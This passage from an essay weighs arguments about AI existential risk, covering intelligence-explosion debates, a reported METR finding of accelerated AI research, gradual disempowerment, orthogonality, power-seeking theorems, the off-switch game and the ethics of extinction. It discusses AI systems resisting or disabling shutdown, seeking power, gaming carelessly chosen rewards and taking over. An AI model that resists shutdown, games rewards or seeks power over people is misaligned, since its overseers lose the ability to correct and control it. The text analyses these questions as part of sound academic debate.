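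Nobody has measured these exponents well for frontier AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls the evidence for hyperbolic growth "not conclusive" but says developers should prepare for such growth. *The limits to explosive growth* quotes economists who found that research productivity is falling sharply, and says this seems to undercut forecasts of explosive growth. In the model, though, falling productivity shows only that β is above zero, not that it is larger than λ. The researchers Erdil and Besiroglu similarly reply that growth can still explode if the difficulty of finding ideas rises slowly enough.

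### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and attacks only the claims about growth. He first objects that these claims are extraordinary and need extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model of hyperbolic growth in which the world's population, now a little over eight billion, would become infinite by 2026.

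He also gives examples of ideas getting harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks are another constraint. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Physical limits matter too, since the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

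His remaining reason is that huge increases in computing power have brought only modest increases in performance. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become that much more intelligent.

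Thorstad argues against Chalmers that the proportionality thesis rests on a single comparison, between Turing, who designed a computer, and an average person, who did not. This comparison shows at most that the thesis held in the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. Thorstad also objects that it equates intelligence with a talent for designing machines, and thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines.

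These objections are strongest against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude. Thorstad says diminishing returns may not severely threaten progress that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Linear gains can also be decisive in a contest. In chess, an extra 400 rating points multiplies the stronger player's odds by about ten, and steady rating gains took programs from losing to the world champion to beating every human player.

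Step 1 requires AI that is better than people at certain kinds of work, and step 4 requires an advantage big enough to win. Neither requires AI as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. A fast intelligence explosion would make step 4 more likely, because people would have less time to notice and correct mistakes. Someone who stops expecting an explosion should therefore lower their estimate for step 4, perhaps by a lot if they were as confident as Yudkowsky.

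### What METR found at Anthropic

Until 2026, the debate about feedback loops drew little on measurements of actual AI research. That changed with *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

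The estimate is quite uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

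To double the overall pace of AI progress, AI must be helping researchers much more than twofold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must provide all the extra growth. For example, if the two used to grow equally fast, software must now grow three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

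Software research needs both labour and computers for experiments. If both matter equally and the supply of computers grows no faster than before, doubling the pace of software progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the labour boost needed by now is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold.

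AI's help must therefore keep growing just to sustain the new pace, so a year of doubled speed doesn't settle whether λ is larger than β. According to Cotra, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. If the help levels off, progress will slow down again. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That counts against one of Thorstad's objections in the short run, but his argument was about much longer periods of growth.

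Outsiders also have to take much of the result on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so a sceptic may reasonably give the result less weight than METR does. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which is some evidence against the suspicion that people who worry about AI found what they were looking for.

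The assessment doesn't show that AI is improving itself without people. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's view that AI cannot yet, entirely on its own, make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training. They also report METR's warning that the acceleration may be limited to tasks a computer can grade and not extend to "messy" ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low.

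Neither the assessment nor the Riemann proof is much evidence of physical power. A system can prove theorems and write software without being able to run a mine or defend a power station. Thorstad points out that better hardware requires minerals, factories and large amounts of energy, and that nobody can make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. A takeover would face similar limits, because an AI that wanted to do without people would first need machines to replace them. People would have to build many of those machines, or at least fail to stop others from building them. So a reader can accept step 1 on the evidence of 2026 and still doubt step 4.

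### Losing control without an explosion

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could permanently lose control without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an AI plotting to seize power. They start by observing that economies and states serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because nothing runs without their work. Most people can buy coffee, for example, because someone needs their labour and pays them for it.

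If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human oversight will lose business to firms that don't. Wages will stop being people's main source of income. A state funded by taxes on AI profits will have little reason to respond to what its citizens want. Each change also makes the others harder to reverse, because companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

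In the milder outcome, people remain well off, perhaps on a state income, but have less and less say over where the economy is going. In the more extreme one, AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

This argument differs from the five steps. It relies on competition between firms and states where step 3 relies on an AI's own reasons for seeking power, and it involves no single superintelligence. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose power this way even if engineers learned to make each AI follow its designers' intentions. Their argument does need a broader version of step 1, because AI has to become more competitive than people in almost every role, including companionship. It also makes some use of longtermist values, since they call the milder outcome an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's life gets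 worse. But someone who just thinks that people should govern themselves would also object to that outcome. Éric Sadin fears something very similar.

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), doubts that disempowerment would go so smoothly. He objects that in such scenarios society slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. Their feedback loops all make matters worse, and none leads people to push back. As examples of resistance, he cites the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 and the recent strikes over AI in creative industries. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowerment as "global and permanent".

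Jedlička concedes that revolts like the machine-breakers' often had only a short-lived direct impact, so they are not an encouraging precedent. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which employers no longer need them. Resistance would have a better chance early on, while people's work still matters. Jedlička notes that many of the workers affected this time are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.

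Jedlička also thinks that belief in a singularity could have large effects even if no singularity comes. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect AI to transform everything may restrict it, fight over it or race to build it. He calls this a "social singularity" and says it could even prevent the technological one. He counts the religious framing of AI among the possible causes of the social singularity. That framing can move people to act whether or not the danger is real, so its influence is not evidence for or against steps 1 to 4.

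## Goals and power

The AI first has aims of its own in steps 2 and 3. Critics often say that the ambitious people in Silicon Valley who warn about such an AI are imagining a machine as ambitious as they are, or a jealous god that tolerates no rivals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun among those who suspect anthropomorphism, the habit of treating things as if they were people.

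Step 2 is that nobody knows how to make sure an AI has the goals its makers intend, and step 3 is that avoiding shutdown and gaining power are useful for most goals. Neither step requires a machine that enjoys ruling, so the charge is unfair. An AI could seek power as a means to its goals, just as most people want money for what they can do with it rather than for its own sake.

### Any goal, or just the wrong one

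Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) relates the thesis to David Hume, who argued in 1738 that reason is the slave of passion and can't produce a passion by itself. Hume was neither transhumanist nor devout. Bostrom thinks Hume's view can support the thesis but that the thesis doesn't presuppose it.

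Step 2 doesn't need such a sweeping claim. It would hold even if a superintelligence could not have most of the strange goals that philosophers invent, as long as training often produced one of the remaining wrong ones. But orthogonality alone can't establish step 2, because it only concerns which goals are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers for defending only the possibility of an intelligent machine with bad goals and then proceeding as if they had shown that one was likely. The criticism is reasonable, because step 2 also needs evidence about how often training produces such goals and how well developers can check for them.

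Step 2 needs evidence that training doesn't reliably produce the intended goals. The claw that only seemed to hold a ball is one example, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), a paper critical of the warning, gives others. Researchers rewarded one program for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top, so it learned to stand the red brick on end. These examples show that simple systems can learn the wrong thing from a carelessly chosen reward, but not how wrong the goals of a much more capable system would be.

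### Would a wiser machine change its mind?

Many people first react to the paperclip story by objecting that anything clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to see that paperclips aren't worth it. Müller and Cannon (2021) develop this objection into a careful argument in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They say that the case for existential risk is invalid because its two premises use "intelligence" in different senses. When its defenders claim that a superintelligence would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, the kind people have, only more of it. But their claim that intelligence can serve any goal is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end.

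Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A chess program resembles the soldier, and it is harmless because it never considers anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to work out that electricity, money and human opponents also affect its results. But a program that could reason that broadly could presumably also ask whether winning at chess is worth it. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that an advanced Go program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but could not think that killing everyone would be bad.

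Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program can consider both thoughts but will accept only what it finds true, just as a more intelligent person is less likely to conclude that the Moon is made of green cheese. If the program's sole goal is to win at Go, "bad" can only mean "leads to fewer wins", and in that sense killing everyone isn't bad if the number of wins stays the same.

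Even a program that reflects on whether another goal would be better has only its current goal to judge by. A machine that maximises paperclips would compare goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and would normally keep the one it had. Häggström allows for exceptions. In one of his stories, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip machine and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor offers it 100 quadrillion paperclips if it obeys, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find if it refuses. The machine changes its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

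Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use these environment-dependent cases to refute a strong form of orthogonality, on which any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence in any environment. The cases are compatible with a weaker form, on which each combination is possible in some environment. They also give no reason to expect intelligence to bring wisdom, since the paperclip machine never discovers that its goal was foolish. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, the machine could drop its goal without being irrational, but it would have no particular reason to pick a kinder one.

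Häggström's reply assumes that the machine has one fixed final goal, which he admits makes the reply a little circular. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to the same assumption because people and other evolved agents have no single goal from which all their other goals follow. An AI that learned from human writing might also end up with a jumble of goals and revise some of them in the light of others, as people do. Müller and Cannon's hope is more realistic for such a system, though people who reflect on their values don't all become kinder.

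Reflection would guarantee safety only if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and learning them compelled it to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. Philosophers dispute every part of it, so on this point the reassurance looks more like a faith than the warning does. Even if the whole Tall Order were true, it would protect people only if the true morality favoured their survival, and Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments for the view that human extinction would be ethically best. Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but doesn't rule it out, so he thinks the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. The young Yudkowsky believed something close to the Tall Order when he was racing to build a superintelligence.

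The five-step argument also avoids the ambiguity, because step 1 requires only AI that outperforms people at the work that confers power. To plan a war, a machine has to consider more than the current battle, but it doesn't have to care about those wider considerations. Müller and Cannon accept that merely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Why different goals could favour the same means

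Bostrom's version of step 3, instrumental convergence, lists five things that would help an agent achieve very different goals: survival, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Later writers added power in general. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives a simple argument for why survival helps. An agent that stays on can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it, which is all it can get once it is off. Staying on therefore adds options and rarely removes any, whether or not the agent has anything like a fear of death.

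Turner and colleagues proved a theorem along these lines, which a small example illustrates. Suppose that shutdown leads to one outcome, while an agent that stays on can choose among three others. Because the agent's goals are unknown, each outcome's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best in only one case in four. If staying on left 99 outcomes open, shutdown would be best in one case in a hundred.

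The theorem doesn't require the rewards to be drawn independently. Any four different rewards, say 9, 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and the 9 goes to shutdown in six of them. More generally, if the futures open after one action include a copy of those open after another, with the outcomes relabelled, then under some conditions on how the environment is laid out, at least as many of these assignments favour the action with more options as favour the other.

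Turner and colleagues define power roughly as the average reward an agent can expect across a range of possible goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average reward is 0.5 for the single shutdown outcome and 0.75 for the best of the three other outcomes.

Their larger example is the video game Pac-Man without its usual scoring. A ghost is about to catch the player on the left, which would freeze the game on a single final screen, while moving in other directions keeps thousands of possibilities open. Under most ways of assigning rewards, a far-sighted player avoids the ghost, even though most of those rewards have nothing to do with the original score. By the same reasoning, a robot crossing a room will tend not to smash a vase, because smashing it removes options, so seeking power in this sense can be harmless.

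The theorem covers only optimal agents, which always take the best available action, in fully observable worlds with finitely many states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman systems are rarely optimal and that most real tasks are only partly observable. Their shutdown result applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that counted only its next reward would have no reason to keep later options open.

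Training strengthens behaviour that earned reward in the past, so a trained system could end up with a set of habits, or an unintended goal like that of the key-collecting program, rather than the goal of maximising reward. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal agents to agents that learn. But Tarsney points out that the theorems in this literature still depend on fairly specific assumptions about agents' goals and the choices they face, so they give only limited support to a claim about nearly all goals and situations.

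The theorem also counts every reshuffling of the rewards equally, but engineers don't assign rewards at random. If they train an AI to shut down on request and the training works, shutdown is the best outcome for that AI however many alternatives it has. Turner and colleagues agree that designers usually try to choose good rewards, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Step 3 therefore relies on step 2. The one-in-four figure describes an AI whose makers had no influence on its goals, so it becomes less relevant the better training works.

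### The off-switch game

Some goals give an agent a reason to accept shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* gives a simple model of Russell's proposed remedy, a robot that aims only at what is best for one person but isn't sure what that is. Suppose the robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person, who knows which value is correct, decide.

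| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 (60%) | If the action is worth −20 (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the person | +10, because the person allows it | 0, because the person presses the switch | 6 |

Deferring is the best choice by a margin of 6. The person's decision carries information the robot lacks, and the robot can use it only by leaving the switch working.

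A robot that was certain the action was worth +10 would get 10 either by acting or by deferring to a person who never made mistakes, so any chance of human error would be a reason to act. When the robot is less certain, its choice depends on how often the person is wrong. With the numbers in the table, deferring is best until the person is wrong about 43 percent of the time, after which the robot should switch itself off. But if the robot puts the probability of +10 at 0.95, acting is worth 8.5, slightly more than deferring to someone who is wrong one time in ten, so the robot has a reason to disable its switch.

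A robot would sometimes be right to prevent people from switching it off. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. But an overconfident robot would treat competent adults the same way. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when people are partly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what they want.

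The robot may also lose its reason to defer if it can find out what the person wants another way. It could disable the switch, get the information and then decide for itself. Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no information about what people want is useless to them.

The game also assumes that the robot's goal is to serve the person. If training has given it a different goal, the person's decision contains no information about how to achieve that goal, and the robot's uncertainty about what people want is no longer a reason to wait. The game shows that resisting shutdown isn't useful for every goal and suggests a goal worth aiming for. Engineers would still have to give a machine that goal, which is the problem in step 2.

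### From useful to catastrophic

The most serious philosophical objection concerns the move from step 3, where power is useful, to step 4, where an AI seeks it. Thorstad distinguishes three claims that are easy to run together:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
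- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

Step 3 is only Goal Realization, the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals. The argument needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad's example is that he could use more money for many purposes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

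Defenders of the argument usually reply that a misaligned AI would lack such scruples. Thorstad answers that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea would be misaligned, but the argument requires an AI that hardly minds disempowering humanity, or that values something else so much that it would do so anyway.

Thorstad doubts that training will go so badly wrong. Russell imagined a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would consider this, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is good evidence that language models don't interpret instructions as crudely as Russell's machine does. It is weaker evidence about how they behave, since a system might give the right answer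 when asked and still do the wrong thing in the middle of a task, and only experiments can settle how often that happens.

Thorstad also questions what the theorem of Turner and colleagues establishes. A tendency to avoid shutdown doesn't imply a tendency to disempower people, since an agent might avoid shutdown in order to keep saving whales. The result also depends on how one counts outcomes. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. In the four-outcome example, replacing shutdown with 97 ways of counting sheep would make Dreamland the best choice in 97 cases out of 100. Either engineers can solve the shutdown problem by adding harmless states, or the number of outcomes is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

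The second conclusion is more plausible. A defender of the theorem could say that trained systems will mostly have goals about the outside world, and so will be indifferent among all the sheep. But this is a claim about what training produces, and counting outcomes can't support it.

Thorstad makes a similar point about reshuffled values. A decent person would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most reshufflings of those preferences would make the person a criminal, because three of the four options are crimes. But this doesn't show that the person was ever likely to become one, because upbringing doesn't assign values at random. Thorstad argues that training a capable AI doesn't either.

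In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow starts by granting that a superintelligence's desires might as well be a random draw. He then asks what such an agent, whom he calls Sia, would probably do if she were perfectly rational. In a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. In more complicated decisions, he finds three biases. Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep her current desires, and to make choices that allow more choices later. The last bias has the same source as the one-in-four result, which is that a single option has to beat the best of several others.

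However, Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play a round of Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. Her bias towards options that leave her more choices later makes her more likely to play. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they still probably won't say it.

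Gallow also thinks the charge of projection has some merit in one case. People have told him that a superintelligence would seek resources because they would cost it so little. But a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this assumes we know something about Sia's desires, and defenders of orthogonality say nobody does. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that the argument for instrumental convergence depends on an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and thinks the existing accounts don't support the argument.

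These objections target the step from power being useful to an AI to the AI causing a catastrophe, and they don't depend on a particular worldview. Thorstad believes his conclusions weaken the case for longtermism, but he doesn't assume longtermism is false to reach them. A committed transhumanist could accept everything he and Gallow say. The missing premise, that training may leave a powerful AI caring far too little about people, isn't transhumanist either, and the way to assess it is to study how AI systems turn out. Gallow calls for more careful empirical work on what desires future systems are likely to have, if they have any.

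Tarsney defends part of step 3 against these critics. He proves that an agent with randomly generated goals will probably choose the more powerful of two positions if it can do everything there that it could do in the other, and more. Such an agent may even accept some risk to get there. But most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and often no suitable measure of power ranks the options.

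But Tarsney argues that convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Such power would let an agent bring about whatever outcome it most wanted, so an observer could see why it might seek that power without knowing its goals. Step 3 is therefore strongest for the AI systems that step 4 is about, and weakest for those with no chance of overpowering humanity. Someone who thinks that no AI could ever overpower humanity has less reason to expect one to try.

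## Why extinction would matter

Step 5 is the claim that losing control to AI, or dying because of it, would be bad enough to justify large efforts to prevent either. Most people would grant this without argument, but some of the best-known writers on the subject argue for it from transhumanist and longtermist premises. Whether the warning needs those premises depends mostly on how likely the disaster is.

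### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* defines existential risk to include lost potential as well as extinction, and applies the term to "Earth-originating intelligent life", not just human beings. According to Torres's Truthdig article *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Bostrom later tied that potential to "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable. On this definition, never reaching technological maturity is an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies.

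Existential catastrophe is therefore different from extinction in the ordinary sense. If people decided never to build superintelligence or settle space, and their descendants lived contentedly on Earth for a million years, humanity would not have gone extinct, but Bostrom's definition would make this a catastrophe. If wise and happy machines gradually replaced people, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but this need not be a catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, because intelligent life from Earth would be flourishing. Torres calls the ordinary meaning "colloquial" and Bostrom's "canonical", and thinks people should care only about the first. Specialists haven't settled how to define existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) says it is not completely clear what the notion amounts to, and discusses whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected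 value.

The reason for caring so much about potential is clearest in an argument by Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*. He assumed that our local supercluster of galaxies contains 10^13 stars, that an advanced civilisation could get 10^42 computer operations per second out of each, and that simulating a human mind takes 10^17. The number of minds that could run at once is then

10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38.

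If a life lasts about a century, every century of delay in settling our local supercluster prevents 10^38 possible lives, or roughly 10^29 per second. A more cautious estimate, which assumes ten billion biological humans around each star, is still more than ten trillion possible lives lost per second.

Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than building everything as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people caused would last for years or decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so lowering existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. He wrote that a utilitarian's first four priorities should all be to reduce existential risk.

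Defending step 5 in this way does depend logically on contested premises. It requires believing that creating happy people is good in itself, and that welfare in the remote future counts for nearly as much as welfare now. Reaching the larger numbers also requires believing that simulated people could have lives worth living. Torres is right that these beliefs go far beyond not wanting everyone to die.

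### Three views of extinction

Torres also gives the clearest account of why step 5 doesn't need transhumanist or religious premises. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) doubts that a superintelligence will kill everyone, but asks what would be bad about it if it did. The answer depends on the difference between *going* extinct, which is a process, and *being* extinct, which is the state that follows. This is roughly like the difference between dying and being dead.

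On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. On further-loss views, the absence of people afterwards is bad too. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends the human future. On pro-extinctionist views, a world without people would be better than one with them.

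Torres distinguishes the views by imagining a superintelligence that uses good arguments, without coercion, to persuade everyone not to have children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years.

| View | The AI kills everyone violently | The AI persuades everyone to stop having children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because of the suffering and the lives cut short | Not bad |
| Further-loss | Very bad, and for many holders mostly because of what never happens afterwards | Still very bad |
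| Pro-extinctionist | Very bad while it happens, though the empty world is an improvement | Good |

The warning about AI concerns the middle column, where all three views agree. Even most pro-extinctionists reject killing. David Benatar, the best-known living pro-extinctionist, accepts only what he calls a dying-extinction, in which people stop having children. Torres names an exception, the Gaia Liberation Front, which calls for exterminating humanity with engineered diseases.

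Painless, instantaneous death is a harder case. Most people would still find something wrong with it, but followers of Epicurus, who held that death can't harm the person who dies, might not. A takeover also might not be quick. Torres adds that knowing the end had come would itself be a torment, since people usually console each other in a disaster by saying that it isn't the end of the world.

Torres, a leading critic of longtermism, holds an equivalence view, "with some qualifications", and supports measures to prevent extinction because of the suffering and death it would involve. Torres therefore accepts the value judgement in step 5, but disagrees about the facts with those who warn of extinction from AI.

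Further-loss views aren't all transhumanist either, though some are, such as the view that extinction would deprive us of immortality and superhuman pleasures. In 1874, long before anyone proposed uploading a mind, the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), the lone survivor mourns the loss of poetry, music, science and laughter. The contemporary philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something involves wanting it to last, so the end of singing, friendship and jokes would be a loss to people who value them now.

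Hans Jonas, whose account of gnosis Deprez used to test whether transhumanism is a religion, gave a different kind of reason. According to Torres, Jonas argued that humans are the only creatures known to be capable of moral responsibility, which makes them "the foothold for a moral universe in the physical world", and that morality would disappear with them. He concluded that people have a duty not to destroy the possibility of life capable of moral responsibility. This duty doesn't depend on how many people there will be or how much they will enjoy their lives, and it doesn't require anyone to become posthuman.

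### Counting the deaths

Even a 1 percent risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths among people alive now, without counting future generations. The table compares that with the expected deaths from smaller risks and adds two estimates of how many people might live in the future. Carl Sagan's estimate, as Torres reports it, assumes that a constant population stays on Earth for another ten million years and that each person lives for a century. Bostrom's later, larger estimate is for digital people spread across the universe.

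| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths among people alive now | Expected loss of future lives on Earth (out of 500 trillion) | Expected loss of future digital lives (out of 10^58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 5 trillion | 10^56 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 500 million | 10^52 |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | 500,000 | 10^49 |

In the bottom row, where the risk is one in a billion, a government would have little interest in preventing eight expected deaths. With Sagan's estimate, the expected loss about equals the number of people murdered worldwide each year, which is a serious problem, but many others are worse. The risk is more important than everything else only in the last column, which assumes both longtermism and digital people.

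The last column also leads to implausible conclusions. If 10^58 lives are at stake, lowering the risk by one part in 10^48 is worth ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. Philosophers call a related problem Pascal's mugging. In Truthdig's version, a stranger threatens to torture trillions of people in a parallel universe unless you hand over five dollars. You can't be certain that he is lying, and with so many people at stake, even a tiny chance that he isn't would justify paying. Torres is right to reject an argument for AI safety that relies on such tiny probabilities, but an argument that begins with a 1 percent risk does not.

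Shulman and Thornley make much the same complaint in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, although they are writing for longtermists. They say the longtermist argument "overshoots" because it would require governments to impose extreme burdens on people now for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would never accept. They propose relying instead on the cost-benefit analysis that officials already use for matters such as road safety, and counting only the present generation.

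They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are a 10 percent existential risk from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and a 5 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17 percent,

or about 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. Shulman and Thornley count only catastrophes that kill at least five billion of the world's nearly nine billion people. On these figures, an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

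AI accounts for more than half of that total, and the AI estimate is the least certain of the three. Ord is a longtermist, so Vavova's worry about irrelevant influences applies to his number as it does to Carlsmith's. Someone who thinks Ord's circle exaggerates can divide his AI estimate by ten, which gives a risk of about 1 percent per century, or 80 million expected deaths.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), provides a way to work out how far the estimate can fall before the present generation's interests stop justifying a big effort. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. But spending might not reduce the risk much. Jones's central case assumes that half of the risk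 would remain at any level of spending, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest.

Even so, if the risk over the next ten years is 1 percent, optimal spending to reduce it in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year. If the risk is half a percent, optimal spending is 8.3 percent. These results give no weight to future generations. Solving Jones's equation shows that optimal spending falls to zero when the risk over the decade is about 1 in 400. The exact threshold depends on how effectively spending reduces the risk, and cheap measures that were more effective than he assumes would be worth buying at lower risks.

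Anyone who puts the risk well above that level therefore doesn't need longtermism to favour a large budget, though it can justify a larger one. For someone who puts the risk at one in a million, nearly the whole case for a large effort depends on longtermism. Between those levels, whether longtermism is needed depends on what a particular safety measure costs. Shulman and Thornley think a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. It would mainly leave out projects that do little for people alive now, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation.

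Longtermism also matters for ranking AI against other problems. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that if only existing people counted, sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of six billion lives, a loss he placed "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. He concluded that preventing extinction would then be very important but not completely dominating. So anyone who says that AI risk must come before every other cause needs either longtermism or a high probability of extinction from AI. Yudkowsky has both, and his probability is high enough to support that ranking without longtermism.

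These calculations count only deaths, but AI existential risk also includes people surviving and permanently losing control. Bostrom considers it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. If only half of takeovers killed everyone, a 1 percent chance of takeover would mean 40 million expected deaths and a 0.5 percent chance that people would survive but never govern themselves again, which anyone who values self-government would consider a loss.

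### The cost of never building it

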